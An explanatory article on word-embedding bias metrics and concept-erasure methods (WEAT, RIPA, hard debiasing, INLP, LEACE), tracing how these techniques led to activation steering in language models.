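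The adjectives associated with women changed most sharply between the 1960s and the 1970s, at the height of the women's movement. *Hysterical* was among the five adjectives most associated with women in 1920 but was not in the top hundred by 1990. Words for competence, such as *logical*, became more associated with women after 1960, while words for physical appearance showed no significant trend. The adjectives most associated with Asian last names included *barbaric* and *monstrous* in 1910, and *inhibited* and *passive* in 1990.

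The embedding's bias also matched stereotypes more closely than it matched actual employment. Crowd workers' ratings of occupational stereotypes explained 66% of the variance in the embedding's bias, while the actual share of women in each occupation explained 45%. When the embedding placed an occupation further toward female than its share of women would predict, the crowd workers also tended to rate it as more female than predicted.

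The trends are more reliable than the zero point. In every decade's embedding, even occupations with equal numbers of men and women were closer to the male words. Some of this offset could come from the constant ‖v₁‖² − ‖v₂‖² in the formula above, because a list's average vector is shorter when its words differ more from one another. Garg and colleagues also caution against focusing on the rank of any single word. They had to leave out Black Americans because their last names overlap too much with those of White Americans.

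### How word frequency gets into the score

Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, objected to the division by length. They call a word w unbiased between x and y if its association with each in the training text is equally strong. For word2vec, the measure of association is pointwise mutual information (PMI), the logarithm of how much more often two words occur together than they would by chance. If the embedding reproduced these statistics perfectly, then an unbiased word would have w · x = w · y. Call this shared value k. The WEAT score of w, with x and y as the only attribute words, is then

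s = (k / ‖w‖) (1/‖x‖ − 1/‖y‖)

This is zero only if x and y have the same length or k is zero. The squared length of a word vector grows roughly in line with the logarithm of the word's frequency, so x and y have the same length only if they are equally common. For example, if w has length 1, k is 1, and x and y have lengths 4 and 5, the cosines are 0.25 and 0.20. So w gets a score of 0.05, although it is equally associated with x and y in the text.

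Ethayarajh and colleagues conclude that WEAT systematically overestimates bias, but their proof shows only that the score is wrong when frequencies differ. The error can also hide a bias. If w · x is 1 and w · y is 1.25, with the same lengths as before, both cosines are 0.25 and the score is zero, even though the word is more strongly associated with y. The argument also depends on defining an unbiased word in terms of dot products. Someone who takes a vector's direction to be its meaning could reject that definition.

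They thought the problem often goes unnoticed for gender because words such as *man* and *woman* are about equally common. But the pronouns *he* and *she* are not. Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues (2023), in *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics Based on Word Embeddings*, counted 11.8 million occurrences of *he* in the English Wikipedia and 3.5 million of *she*. Both words are on the lists that Caliskan and colleagues used.

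To find out whether this affects the score, Valentini and colleagues randomly shuffled all the words of Wikipedia five times. Shuffling preserved each word's frequency but removed its context, so no gender associations remained. They trained word2vec and GloVe embeddings on the shuffled text and computed s for each word. More frequent words had more male scores, and the effect was large for words that occurred about 10,000 times or more. In GloVe, rare words tended to have female scores.

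This is better evidence than the proof because it doesn't assume perfect reconstruction. It also suggests that length is only part of the problem. Earlier studies had found that common and rare words lie in different regions of an embedding, so a common word may resemble *he* just because both are common. Using dot products instead of cosines would not necessarily fix this.

### Door and curtain

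The second objection from Ethayarajh and colleagues concerns the effect size. If each target list has a single word, the effect size is always 2 or −2, however small the difference between the words. To see why, let D be the gap between the two averages of s, and V the average variance within the two lists. For lists of equal size,

effect size = D / √(V + D²/4)

With one word per list, V is zero and the fraction is 2 or −2. With longer lists, it can take any value in between. The fraction measures the gap between the lists relative to the spread within them. The 1.81 for careers and families means that the gap was more than four times the typical spread within a list, though the gap itself could still be small.

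Ethayarajh and colleagues used this to produce contradictory verdicts about *door* and *curtain*:

| Attribute words | Gap between *door* and *curtain* | Effect size | p | Verdict on *door* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *masculine* / *feminine* | 0.021 | 2.0 | 0.0 | more male |
| *girlish* / *boyish* | −0.042 | −2.0 | 0.5 | inconclusive |
| *woman* / *man* | 0.071 | 2.0 | 0.0 | more female |

They describe the first and third results as highly significant. But two words can be split into two lists in only two ways, and the formula counts only splits with a gap strictly larger than the real one. The p-value can therefore only be 0, if the real gap is positive, or 0.5, if it is negative. The test is unsuitable for single words, and Caliskan and colleagues had advised against using it on them.

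The gap itself still changes sign. The difference between *masculine* and *feminine* is a different vector from the difference between *man* and *woman*, and *door* minus *curtain* leans male along one and female along the other. Longer word lists average over such accidents, but someone still has to choose the words. Two papers from 2018 had already tried to reduce that freedom of choice. *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* took much longer attribute lists from LIWC, a set of standard word lists, and again found European American names more strongly associated with pleasantness than African American ones. *What are the biases in my word embedding?* generated the tests automatically and asked crowd workers whether the results matched human stereotypes, which they largely did.

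### RIPA and other repairs

As a replacement, Ethayarajh and colleagues proposed the relational inner product association (RIPA). One takes the differences x − y for a set of word pairs, without rescaling the words first, and finds their first principal component b, of length 1. The score of w is just

RIPA = w · b

The vector w keeps its length, and only b has a fixed one. For a single pair, b is (x − y)/‖x − y‖, so a word with w · x = w · y scores zero however common x and y are. DirectBias lacks this property, because Bolukbasi and colleagues rescaled every word before computing g. Under perfect reconstruction, RIPA for word2vec also has a direct interpretation in terms of the text:

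RIPA = K log [p(w | x) / p(w | y)]

where K depends on the pair but not on w. One can therefore compute the score that the text alone would predict and compare it with the score in the embedding. On a word2vec embedding of Wikipedia, with negative numbers for female, *nurse* went from −0.190 in the text to −1.047 in the embedding. On average, the absolute scores of 68 stereotyped words rose from 0.253 to 0.450, while those of 200 randomly chosen neutral words barely moved (0.125 and 0.119). The text figures depend on an estimated constant, but the contrast between the two groups is hard to explain that way. Ethayarajh and colleagues attribute it to indirect similarity: *nurse* is drawn towards *woman* by shared neighbours as well as by direct contact.

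RIPA has no significance test, because whether an association is due to chance depends on how often the words occur together in the training text, which can't be determined from the vectors alone. The same argument counts against WEAT's p-values. RIPA also needs pairs, because its principal component depends on how the words are matched, whereas a difference in means does not. *Man* and *woman* form an obvious pair, but the pleasant and unpleasant lists give no basis for pairing *caress* with *abuse* rather than *filth*. The choice of pairs can also affect RIPA's results. They are stable when the pairs have nearly parallel differences, but where they don't, as with *door* and *curtain*, the sign can flip as well.

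Valentini and colleagues measured bias without vectors. They count how often a word occurs near the female words and near the male words, turn the counts into probabilities, and take the logarithm of their ratio. For single words, this is the logarithm in the RIPA formula. On shuffled text, the measure showed no clear dependence on frequency, only a slight male lean throughout. But direct counts miss synonyms and are noisy for rare words. Bolukbasi and colleagues had also pointed out that counts can mislead, since people write "male nurse" several times more often than "female nurse" because they assume that nurses are women.

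WEAT is still used. *Gender stereotypes embedded in natural language are stronger in more economically developed and individualistic countries* applied it to embeddings from 82 language editions of Wikipedia and from web text in 75 languages. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) advises treating its results with caution because of the 2019 proof, whereas *The BIAS Detection Framework* (2024), which covers European languages, relies on the permutation test to guard against spurious effect sizes. The permutation test guards against chance differences, but not against the effect of word frequency. If the words in X are more common than those in Y, the artefact that Valentini and colleagues found will create a gap between the two lists' scores, and that gap will be significant in the permutation test. Matching the two lists of targets for frequency would be a more direct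 remedy.

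## Did removing the direction remove the bias?

Hard debiasing sets every neutral word's score along the gender direction to zero, so Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, looked instead at the neutral words' positions relative to one another. They tested the hard-debiased Google News vectors and GN-GloVe, which Zhao and colleagues had trained to keep gender in a reserved part of each vector. They compared each with an ordinary embedding of the same text.

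They first set aside words that are gendered by definition, such as *mother* and *queen*, then labelled the remaining words male or female by their projection on *he* − *she* in the original embedding. If debiasing had removed the bias, nobody should be able to predict these labels from the debiased vectors.

### The neighbours stay the same

In one test, Gonen and Goldberg took the 500 words that leaned most strongly male before debiasing and the 500 that leaned most strongly female, and sorted them into two clusters with k-means. This algorithm puts each point with the nearer of two cluster averages, recomputes the averages, and repeats until nothing changes. It doesn't use the male and female labels, but the clusters matched them for 99.9% of the words before hard debiasing and still matched them for 92.5% afterward.

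In another test, they trained a classifier on 1,000 of the 5,000 most gendered words and tested it on the other 4,000. The classifier was a support vector machine (SVM) with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, which can separate two classes with a curved boundary. They also counted how many of each word's nearest neighbours had originally leaned male, and correlated that count with the word's own original lean.

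| | Google News, original | Hard-debiased | GloVe | GN-GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters match gender | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Classifier accuracy | 98.25% | 88.88% | 98.65% | 96.53% |
| Neighbour correlation | 0.741 | 0.686 | 0.773 | 0.736 |
| Neighbour correlation, professions | 0.747 | 0.606 | 0.820 | 0.792 |

Guessing would score about 50% in the first two rows. Gonen and Goldberg also repeated three WEAT tests with first names as the gendered words, and all three associations were still significant in both debiased embeddings.

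Their explanation is that most pairs of words keep their old similarity, almost by definition. The formulas bear this out. If two words of length 1 have components a and b along the gender direction, their cosine after removal and rescaling is

(u · v − ab) / √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

The average occupation had a component of about 0.08 along the gender direction. If two words have components of this size and a cosine of 0.5, removing the direction lowers their cosine to 0.497. Even if both components are 0.3, the cosine only falls to 0.45. So *nurse* is no longer closer to *she* than to *he*, but it is still close to *receptionist*, *caregiver* and *teacher*, which have lost their gender components too.

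Gonen and Goldberg worry less about analogies than about the associations that remain between stereotypically gendered words. A program that screens job applications could learn from past decisions to favour applications with stereotypically male words, then also favour those with words whose vectors are nearby, without ever using *he* or *she*.

Some of the pattern that remains after debiasing reflects topic. The most male words in the hard-debiased vocabulary included *rookie*, *training camp* and *journeyman*, and the most female ones included *bra* and *breastfeeding*. A good embedding should put *rookie* near *training camp*. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) make a similar point in *Null It Out* about *chemist*, which may count as male by its neighbours only because it is close to other scientific professions. This affects whether the leftover pattern should be called bias, but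 a classifier can use it either way.

The clustering result also shows that most of the leftover gender information was linear. With two clusters, k-means divides the space along a flat boundary halfway between the two cluster averages, so a linear classifier could label at least 92.5% of those 1,000 words correctly after debiasing. Hard debiasing had removed the wrong direction, or too few directions.

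### A theorem in defence of projection

In the same year, Ethayarajh and colleagues proved that under certain conditions, removing directions is equivalent to training on an unbiased corpus. They relied on an earlier result that word2vec implicitly factorises a table M of PMI values, each minus a constant. Training tries to make the entry M(w, c) equal to w · c′, where c′ is the output vector of c. A word is unbiased in their sense if its entries for the two words of a pair are equal. For a set of pairs (x, y), the proof goes as follows:

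1. If the vectors reproduce the table exactly, w is unbiased when w · (x′ − y′) = 0 for every pair.
2. Exact reproduction also makes the output vectors a fixed multiple of the input vectors, so x′ − y′ = λ(x − y).
3. Removing every direction x − y from w makes w · (x − y) = 0 for every pair.
4. Hence w · (x′ − y′) = 0 too, and a table rebuilt from the debiased vectors has equal entries for x and y.

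The first condition is to remove the whole span of the differences, meaning every direction formed by adding multiples of them. Removing only the principal component is not enough. For the differences (2, 0) and (1, 1) in the earlier example, the principal component points 13.3 degrees above the horizontal. Once it is gone, a word can still have a component along (−0.23, 0.97), which has a dot product of −0.46 with the first difference and 0.74 with the second. The word would then lean in opposite directions on the two pairs.

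The second condition is that nobody rescales the vectors beforehand. Rescaling x and y to length 1 changes w · x and w · y by different factors, so we can no longer rebuild the table. Finally, the embedding must reproduce the table without error, which a 300-dimensional embedding cannot do for a large vocabulary. The 2016 algorithm met none of these conditions.

(The second step of the proof has a further assumption, that all the pairs have the same difference vector. If this were exactly true, the span would be a single line and the principal component would lie along it. The condition about spans therefore only matters when the assumption is slightly false.)

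The theorem also doesn't cover pairs outside the set. A word with no component along *woman* − *man* can still have one along *policewoman* − *policeman* if the two differences are not parallel. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest this may be why Gonen and Goldberg could still cluster the words.

Their definition of bias compares how often *nurse* occurs with *man* and with *woman*, but doesn't restrict how often *nurse* occurs with *receptionist*. A corpus could be unbiased in this sense and still produce the clusters that Gonen and Goldberg found, so the theorem and the experiments don't contradict each other.

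Ravfogel and colleagues came close to testing the theorem's procedure. They removed the differences between the words in all ten 2016 pairs from a GloVe embedding, and a linear classifier could still recover the original lean of 80.7% of the words.

Ethayarajh and colleagues found another problem, in the choice of words to debias. Bolukbasi and colleagues had used a classifier to extend their list of gender-specific words, and the extended list contained *wolf cub* but not *godfather*. Hard debiasing is meant to remove stereotypical analogies and keep appropriate ones, but with this list it preserved 80.0% of the strongly gendered stereotypical analogies and only 16.5% of the appropriate ones.

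As an alternative, they computed one direction from pairs such as *man* and *woman*, and another from stereotyped pairs such as *doctor* and *midwife*. They then debiased a word, using the same projection as before, only if it had a larger component along the second direction than along the first. This rule preserved 94.9% of the appropriate analogies and 36.7% of the stereotypical ones.

### Learning the directions from labels

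If people can't think of all the relevant pairs, an algorithm might find the directions instead. Ravfogel and colleagues used *he* − *she* only to label words as male or female. Their method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), then repeats three steps:

1. train a linear classifier, which predicts the label from the sign of w · x + b;
2. remove the direction w from every vector, so that this classifier becomes useless;
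3. train a new classifier on what remains.

It stops when new classifiers do no better than guessing. (The nullspace of the classifier is the set of vectors for which w · x is zero.)

They tried it on GloVe vectors with 7,500 male-leaning, 7,500 female-leaning and 7,500 neutral words. At first, a linear classifier could tell the two genders apart perfectly. Its accuracy fell to 54.4% after ten rounds, compared with 80.7% after removing the ten hand-picked directions. After 35 rounds it was 49.3%. The k-means clusters no longer matched gender either.

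A small neural network with one hidden layer still recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy. The RBF classifier that Gonen and Goldberg had used did no better than chance on the same vectors, so one non-linear classifier's failure is weak evidence that the information is gone. The correlation between a profession's original gender lean and that of its neighbours fell only from 0.852 to 0.734.

One possible explanation for these results is that the embedding consists of many small groups of related words, most of which lean either male or female. INLP could shift the groups until no flat boundary separates male from female overall, while the words within each group stay together. A neural network could then learn which way each group leans.

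In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) explain why INLP needed so many rounds. A linear SVM chooses its direction mainly from the points closest to the boundary. Removing that direction has little effect on most of each class, so the class averages may still be far apart. They instead removed the difference-in-means direction once, a method they called Mean Projection.

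| | Original | INLP | Mean Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier, two genders | 100% | 50.5% (14 rounds) | 50.6% |
| Small neural network | – | 85.0% | 81.6% |
| Neighbour correlation, professions | 0.852 | 0.734 | 0.745 |
| Changes among 120 neighbours of random words | – | 43 | 8 |
| Agreement with human similarity ratings | 0.373 | 0.489 | 0.385 |

One projection did as well as 14 rounds of INLP against a linear classifier and disturbed the rest of the embedding less. INLP looks better in the last row, but Haghighatkhah and colleagues suspected that the difference was unrelated to gender. They applied one Mean Projection and then removed 34 random directions, mostly ones along which the vectors vary a lot. Agreement with the human ratings rose to 0.478 on average. Removing random directions alone brought it to 0.447. Most of INLP's apparent improvement therefore came from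 having fewer dimensions.

### Why equal means defeat a linear classifier

Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved a general result that explains why Mean Projection works. A linear classifier can do no better than a constant guess exactly when the classes have the same mean. "Better" here means a lower average loss, where the loss is a number that measures how wrong a score is. The loss has to be convex, meaning that the loss of an average score is never more than the average of the losses. Squared error and the log loss used in logistic regression are both convex.

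Suppose there are two classes, A and B, with means μ_A and μ_B, and the classifier gives each vector x the score w · x + b. If the means are equal, the classifier cannot win:

1. The average score in A is w · μ_A + b, and the average score in B is w · μ_B + b.
2. By convexity, the classifier would do at least as well if it gave every member of a class that class's average score.
3. Since μ_A = μ_B, the two average scores are the same number, so a constant guess does at least as well as the classifier.

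If the means differ, some linear classifier does win. Belrose and colleagues show this with log loss, but squared error makes the algebra shorter. Label the members of A with 1 and those of B with 0, and let p be the share of A. The best constant guess is p, and its average squared error is p(1 − p). Now let d = μ_A − μ_B, let μ be the mean of all the vectors, and replace the constant guess with

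p + ε d · (x − μ)

for a small positive number ε. Multiplying out the square gives an average error of

p(1 − p) − 2ε p(1 − p) ‖d‖² + ε² × (average of (d · (x − μ))²)

If ε is small enough, the second term outweighs the third, so predicting along the difference in means gives a lower error than the constant guess.

None of this applies to accuracy, the share of correct answers. Suppose that class A has nine words at 1 and one at −9, and class B has ten words at 0. Both means are 0, but the rule "above 0.5 is A" gets 19 of the 20 words right. On log loss, the score x − 0.5 does worse than a constant guess, averaging 0.93 against 0.69, because it is confidently wrong about the word at −9. Haghighatkhah and colleagues had warned that outliers can cause this problem, and they proposed a version that uses a kind of median. That version takes a lot of computation in 300 dimensions, and the mean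 worked well on real word vectors anyway.

### The wrong direction and the right one

A small example shows how the 2019 findings are consistent with the theorem about means. Suppose two female-leaning words average (3, 1) and two male-leaning words average (0, 0), so the class means differ by (3, 1). Someone who treats the first coordinate as gender removes the direction (1, 0), while someone who uses the difference in means removes (3, 1).

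| Word | Original | After removing (1, 0) | After removing (3, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female 1 | (2.8, 1.6) | (0, 1.6) | (−0.2, 0.6) |
| Female 2 | (3.2, 0.4) | (0, 0.4) | (0.2, −0.6) |
| Male 1 | (−0.05, 0.15) | (0, 0.15) | (−0.05, 0.15) |
| Male 2 | (0.05, −0.15) | (0, −0.15) | (0.05, −0.15) |

Removing (1, 0) takes away most of the difference, but the means are still 1 apart in the second coordinate. A linear classifier that labels every word above 0.3 in that coordinate female gets all four words right. Hard debiasing had the same problem, because words that lean male or female also differ, on average, in topic and style, and a direction computed from ten word pairs doesn't capture all of these differences.

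Removing (3, 1) makes both means (0, 0), so by the theorem no linear classifier can achieve a lower convex loss than a constant guess. But the female words are now further from the centre than the male ones. A rule that calls a word female if the absolute value of its second coordinate is larger than 0.3 again gets all four right. The neural networks that recovered gender after INLP and Mean Projection could use this kind of difference, which doesn't affect the means.

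### LEACE and its oracle variant

Mean Projection equalises the means, but so do many other transformations. Belrose and colleagues looked for the one that changes the vectors least, as measured by the average squared distance, and called it least-squares concept erasure (LEACE). For two classes, their formula reduces to

x′ = x − [d · Σ⁻¹(x − μ) / (d · Σ⁻¹d)] d

where Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the coordinates vary together. Like Mean Projection, LEACE moves each vector only along d. Mean Projection sets the component along d to zero. LEACE replaces it with the best linear guess that one could make from the rest of the vector. The rest of the vector has the same mean in both classes, so the guess does too, and the vector usually moves less.

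Belrose and colleagues compared LEACE with INLP on BERT, a transformer that Google released in 2018. They wanted to erase information about each word's part of speech, using 18 categories such as noun and verb. LEACE removed 17 dimensions, while twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 and still left a classifier able to do better than always guessing the most common category.

They also erased part-of-speech information at every layer of several language models. For a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters, the loss in predicting text rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE, and to 3.24 with an orthogonal projection (equivalent to Mean Projection when there are two classes). Erasing random directions left the loss at 0.69. A researcher using only the orthogonal projection would have overestimated how much the model relies on parts of speech.

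In a test closer to the debiasing debate, they erased gender from BERT's vectors for short biographies, then predicted each person's profession. Accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. The typical gap between men and women in how often the classifier recognised their true profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. But when they retrained the classifier on the erased vectors, the gap rose to 0.158.

This can happen because equal means across all biographies don't guarantee equal means among the nurses, as Ravfogel and colleagues had already noted. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proved that equalizing the means overall conflicts with equalizing them within each profession. Suppose that 80% of the women are nurses and 20% are surgeons, and the reverse is true of the men. If a linear score has the same average for men and women within each profession, n for nurses and s for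 surgeons, its overall averages are 0.8n + 0.2s for women and 0.2n + 0.8s for men. These are equal only if n = s, in which case the score cannot distinguish the professions on average.

So if gender and profession are related, you can't have equal means overall, equal means within each profession, and a linear signal for profession all at once. He and colleagues offer a variant of LEACE that equalises the means within each profession, or other task label, and lets the overall means differ. They also point out that ordinary LEACE guarantees equal means only on the data used to fit it.

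An even smaller change is possible if every example's label is available when one applies the eraser. EleutherAI, the research group behind much of this work, calls this method Oracle LEACE. With two classes of equal size, one subtracts d/2 from every vector in the first class and adds d/2 to every vector in the second. This moves both class means to the midpoint between them and changes nothing else.

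However, the shift depends on the label, so the shifted values can reveal the class. Suppose the vectors have a single coordinate, with the values 0, 1, 1, 1 in class A and 0, 0, 0, 1 in class B. The best possible rule for predicting the class from the value is right 75% of the time. The means are 0.75 and 0.25, so Oracle LEACE subtracts 0.25 from A and adds 0.25 to B. The values are now −0.25 and 0.75 in class A, and 0.25 and 1.25 in class B. Both means are 0.5, but anyone who memorises the four values can identify the class every time.

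EleutherAI observed this in preliminary experiments with real networks. A network trained from scratch on the altered data was often better at extracting the concept than one trained on the original data. Ordinary LEACE can't backfire this way, because it applies the same rule to every vector without using its label.

### Erasing what a non-linear classifier can find

*Nurse* and *receptionist* would still be neighbours after LEACE, so researchers have also tried to remove non-linear information. *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (2022) describes a method that maps the vectors into a larger space, where a flat boundary corresponds to a curved one in the original space, and removes the concept there. This hid gender from classifiers that used the same mapping, but not from other non-linear classifiers.

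Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no method can stop every non-linear classifier from detecting a concept without damaging the vectors, unless one knows in detail how the data arose. In their worst case, the vectors encode the concept like an encrypted message. An erasure method would have to find the information before removing it, which could be as hard as breaking the encryption.

More recent methods can greatly reduce non-linear recovery. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) describes a method that projects the vectors onto fewer dimensions and tries to match the classes' whole distributions, not just their means. In tests that included gender in GloVe, the concept became steadily harder to recover as fewer dimensions remained, and in some settings accuracy dropped to near chance. But removing each dimension can also remove other information. According to *Principled Nonlinear Concept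 Erasure and Steering* (2026), the earlier non-linear methods offer only limited guarantees that the erasure is complete.

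## How did the techniques reach language models?

The techniques reached language models by more than one route. Bias researchers, who had been removing directions from word embeddings, did the same with sentence encoders in 2020 and a text generator a year later. The researchers who made steering popular in 2023 mostly credit other predecessors, including work on word analogies and image generators and earlier methods of changing a model's activations.

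### Smile vectors

The image generators of the mid-2010s turned a latent vector, a list of about a hundred numbers, into a picture. Radford, Metz and Chintala (2016) tried the word-analogy arithmetic of Mikolov and colleagues on one of these generators. They took latent vectors that produced smiling women, subtracted vectors for women with neutral expressions, added vectors for men with neutral expressions, and got pictures of smiling men. Single vectors gave unstable results, so they averaged three for each description.

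Larsen and colleagues (2016) used a network that could also turn a photograph back into a latent vector, so they could average the vectors of a large collection of labelled faces. For each attribute, such as wearing glasses, they subtracted the average vector of the faces without it from the average vector of the faces with it. In *Sampling Generative Networks*, White (2016) called one of these differences the smile vector. Adding a larger multiple of it to a face's latent vector gives the face a broader smile, which is steering by difference in means applied to images instead of text.

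White also encountered the method's main weakness. In the collection of celebrity photographs, women smiled more often than men, so the smile vector made faces less masculine as well as happier. Suppose one latent coordinate is 1 for women and −1 for men. If women make up 60% of the smiling faces and 40% of the others, the averages of that coordinate are 0.2 and −0.2, and the smile vector has a gender component of 0.4. White fixed this by balancing the groups before averaging. With equal numbers of men and women in each group, both averages are zero and the gender component disappears. Balancing also separated smiling from having an open mouth, which mostly go together in photographs.

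The debiasing researchers of the same year had the opposite worry, since they wanted a gender direction with nothing else in it.

### From a maze to GPT-2-XL

In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) name these smile vectors and the word analogies of 2013 as forerunners of their method, activation addition. Several of them had also tried the idea on a much smaller network, which moved a mouse through a maze towards cheese. They computed a "cheese vector" by subtracting the network's activations in a maze without cheese from its activations in the same maze with cheese. When they subtracted this vector from the activations during a run, the mouse ignored the cheese. A second vector attracted the mouse to the top right corner, and the two vectors could be used together.

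In May 2023 the team published a post about doing the same with GPT-2-XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. They subtracted the activations for one prompt from those for another, such as "Hate" from "Love". They used a single pair of prompts for each vector and said in a footnote that they had not yet tried averaging. When someone else tried combining several pairs, a commenter pointed to White's smile vector as a precedent.

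Other researchers had already changed what language models write by altering their activations, but their methods took more work. Dathathri and colleagues (2020) trained a separate classifier for each attribute, such as positive sentiment, and used it to adjust the activations as the model wrote. Subramani and colleagues (2022) introduced the term "steering vector". They kept a model's weights fixed and used gradient descent, the step-by-step method also used to train networks, to find a vector that would make the model produce a given sentence. They could then change a sentence's sentiment with simple arithmetic on these vectors. Their method required a new search for each vector, whereas activation addition needs only a subtraction.

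### The dispute over novelty

The May 2023 post claimed that the team were the first to steer a language model by adding activation vectors found without an optimiser. More broadly, it claimed that activation additions were a new way of interacting with language models. One reader called the work the most impressive concrete achievement in alignment they had seen, but others thought the post made the idea look newer than it was.

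The first objection concerned *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, a December 2022 paper by Ilharco and colleagues. They had fine-tuned a model (trained it further on a particular task), subtracted the old weights from the new ones, and then added or subtracted the difference to change the model's behaviour. The objector asked how activation addition differed from this and whether it worked better. Turner replied that task arithmetic requires fine-tuning, while activation addition leaves the weights unchanged. Another commenter added that activation addition also needs far less data and computation. But nobody had compared the two methods' results directly.

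A commenter with the username jsteinhardt argued more generally that all such methods are variations on one idea. Researchers choose whether to learn a direction or compute it by averaging, whether to change the weights or the activations, and whether to work with images or text. jsteinhardt considered even the first choice minor, because averaging is roughly equivalent to one step of gradient descent. In this view, the team had "adapted some well-explored ideas" to a use that interested them.

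For a linear classifier, this last remark is exactly right. Label the vectors in class A with 1 and those in class B with 0, let p be the share of A, and start from the best constant guess, so that the classifier's direction w is zero. The gradient of the log loss with respect to w is then

average of (p − label) x = −p(1 − p) d

where d is the difference in means. Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so its first step takes w from zero to a positive multiple of d. Only the later steps turn w away from d, as the classifier begins to pay more attention to the examples it still gets wrong. The remark fits Subramani and colleagues' method less well, because their gradient passes through the whole language model and their target was a sentence, not a label.

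This criticism refutes the broad claim of novelty, given what Larsen and White had done with faces. The narrow claim is more defensible, since the earlier language-model methods the team cited all involved training a classifier or searching for a vector. After the discussion, the team expanded their comparison with task arithmetic. In the later paper, Turner and colleagues sort earlier work by how researchers obtained the vector and whether they applied it to weights or activations, two of the three choices in the comment.

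### From sentence encoders to text generators

Meanwhile, researchers studying bias were adapting their methods to language models. Bolukbasi and colleagues' algorithm needs one fixed vector for *she*, but an encoder such as BERT gives the word a different vector in every sentence. *Towards Debiasing Sentence Representations* (Liang et al., 2020) solved this by collecting many ordinary sentences that contained a gendered word and replacing that word with its counterpart. The resulting pairs of sentences, which differed only in gender, took the place of word pairs such as *she* and *he*.

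They then followed the 2016 method. They computed a vector for each sentence, found the directions along which the pairs varied most, and subtracted each sentence's projection on those directions. The variety of sentences matters for the same reason as the ten word pairs did in 2016. A single pair about a doctor could bring in whatever the encoder associates with male and female doctors, but this should partly cancel across hundreds of pairs about other things. They checked the result with a version of WEAT that other researchers had adapted to sentences in 2019.

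In another paper, from 2021, Liang and colleagues applied iterative nullspace projection to the text generator GPT-2. Before the model scored the candidates for each token, they removed the bias directions from its final vector. They then mixed the resulting probabilities with the original ones to keep the text fluent.

Two years before the post about GPT-2-XL, researchers were already editing a language model's activations with a method derived directly from word-embedding debiasing. Unlike activation addition, this method removes a component instead of pushing the output towards something, and it edits only the final vector, after the last layer. It can therefore change only how the model scores the next token, whereas an edit in a middle layer can also change what later layers compute.

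### Probes and truth directions

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a network's activations to find out whether a concept can be read from them. Kim and colleagues (2018) used probes to find directions that represent concepts, as part of a method for explaining image classifiers. To study how a network uses stripes, they collected its activations for pictures of striped things and for random pictures, then trained a linear classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart. The concept activation vector v is the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary.

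They then asked whether stripes matter to the network's verdict that a picture shows a zebra. If f(h) is the zebra score as a function of the activation h, its rate of change along v is

S = ∇f(h) · v

where ∇f(h), the gradient, records how the score responds to a small change in each coordinate of h. A positive S means that a small step towards "striped" would raise the zebra score. The final measure is the share of zebra pictures for which S is positive. The resemblance to steering is close: Kim and colleagues calculated what an extremely small step along v would do, and steering takes an actual step of a chosen size.

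Two of Kim's co-authors, Martin Wattenberg and Fernanda Viégas, also co-wrote the June 2023 paper by Li and colleagues that introduced inference-time intervention (ITI), a way to make a language model answer more truthfully. Li and colleagues trained a probe on the output of each attention head, one of the parallel units that make up the attention part of a layer. Probes on the best heads recognised truthful answers with 83.3% accuracy, according to the course notes *Steering* (Loftus, Gandikota and Troitskii, 2024). While the model was writing, Li and colleagues shifted the activations of the heads whose probes were most accurate along a "truth direction".

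Li and colleagues tried two candidates for this direction, the probe's own and the average activation for truthful answers minus the average for false ones. The difference in means worked better, so they used probes to decide where to intervene and averages to decide in which direction. Turner and colleagues describe ITI as a similar method developed independently of theirs. The two came about a month apart.

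Later in 2023, Marks and Tegmark reported a similar pattern in *The Geometry of Truth*, using simple true and false statements, such as which country a city is in. Probes trained by logistic regression distinguished true statements from false ones well, but moving activations along the difference in means was more effective at making a model treat a false statement as true, or the reverse. Researchers now often cite this paper for the difference in means, although Schmidt had averaged lists of gendered words in 2015 and Larsen and colleagues had used the operation on faces.

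### From debiasing to a theory of steering

At the end of 2023, Nora Belrose wrote a post for EleutherAI explaining why the difference in means had done so well for Marks and Tegmark. Belrose had worked on concept erasure, which shared co-authors connect to earlier research on debiasing word embeddings. Hila Gonen and Yoav Goldberg showed in 2019 that hard debiasing left most of the bias in place. In 2020 they co-wrote the paper on iterative nullspace projection, with Shauli Ravfogel as first author. Ravfogel then co-wrote LEACE, with Belrose as first author.

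The difficulty is that nobody knows in advance which direction the later layers of a network use to read a concept. Belrose therefore looked for a change that works for every linear classifier that is any good, where "any good" means that it achieves a lower loss than a constant guess. Suppose the classifier gives each vector x the score w · x + b and is meant to score class A higher than class B. Using the fact about convex losses from the proof for LEACE, one can argue as follows:

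1. If every vector received the average score of its class, the loss would be no higher than before.
2. If the average score in A were no higher than in B, some constant between the two averages would do at least as well, and the classifier would not beat a constant guess.
3. So the average score is higher in A, which means that w · d is positive.

Adding a positive multiple of d to an activation therefore raises the score of every such classifier, and no other direction guarantees this. If v points in any other direction, consider a classifier whose direction is a small positive multiple of d/‖d‖ − v/‖v‖. Its dot product with d is positive, so with a suitable constant it beats a constant guess. But its dot product with v is negative, so adding v lowers its score. A probe's own direction may well work better than d for that probe, but d is the safe choice when the network might use the concept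 differently from the probe.

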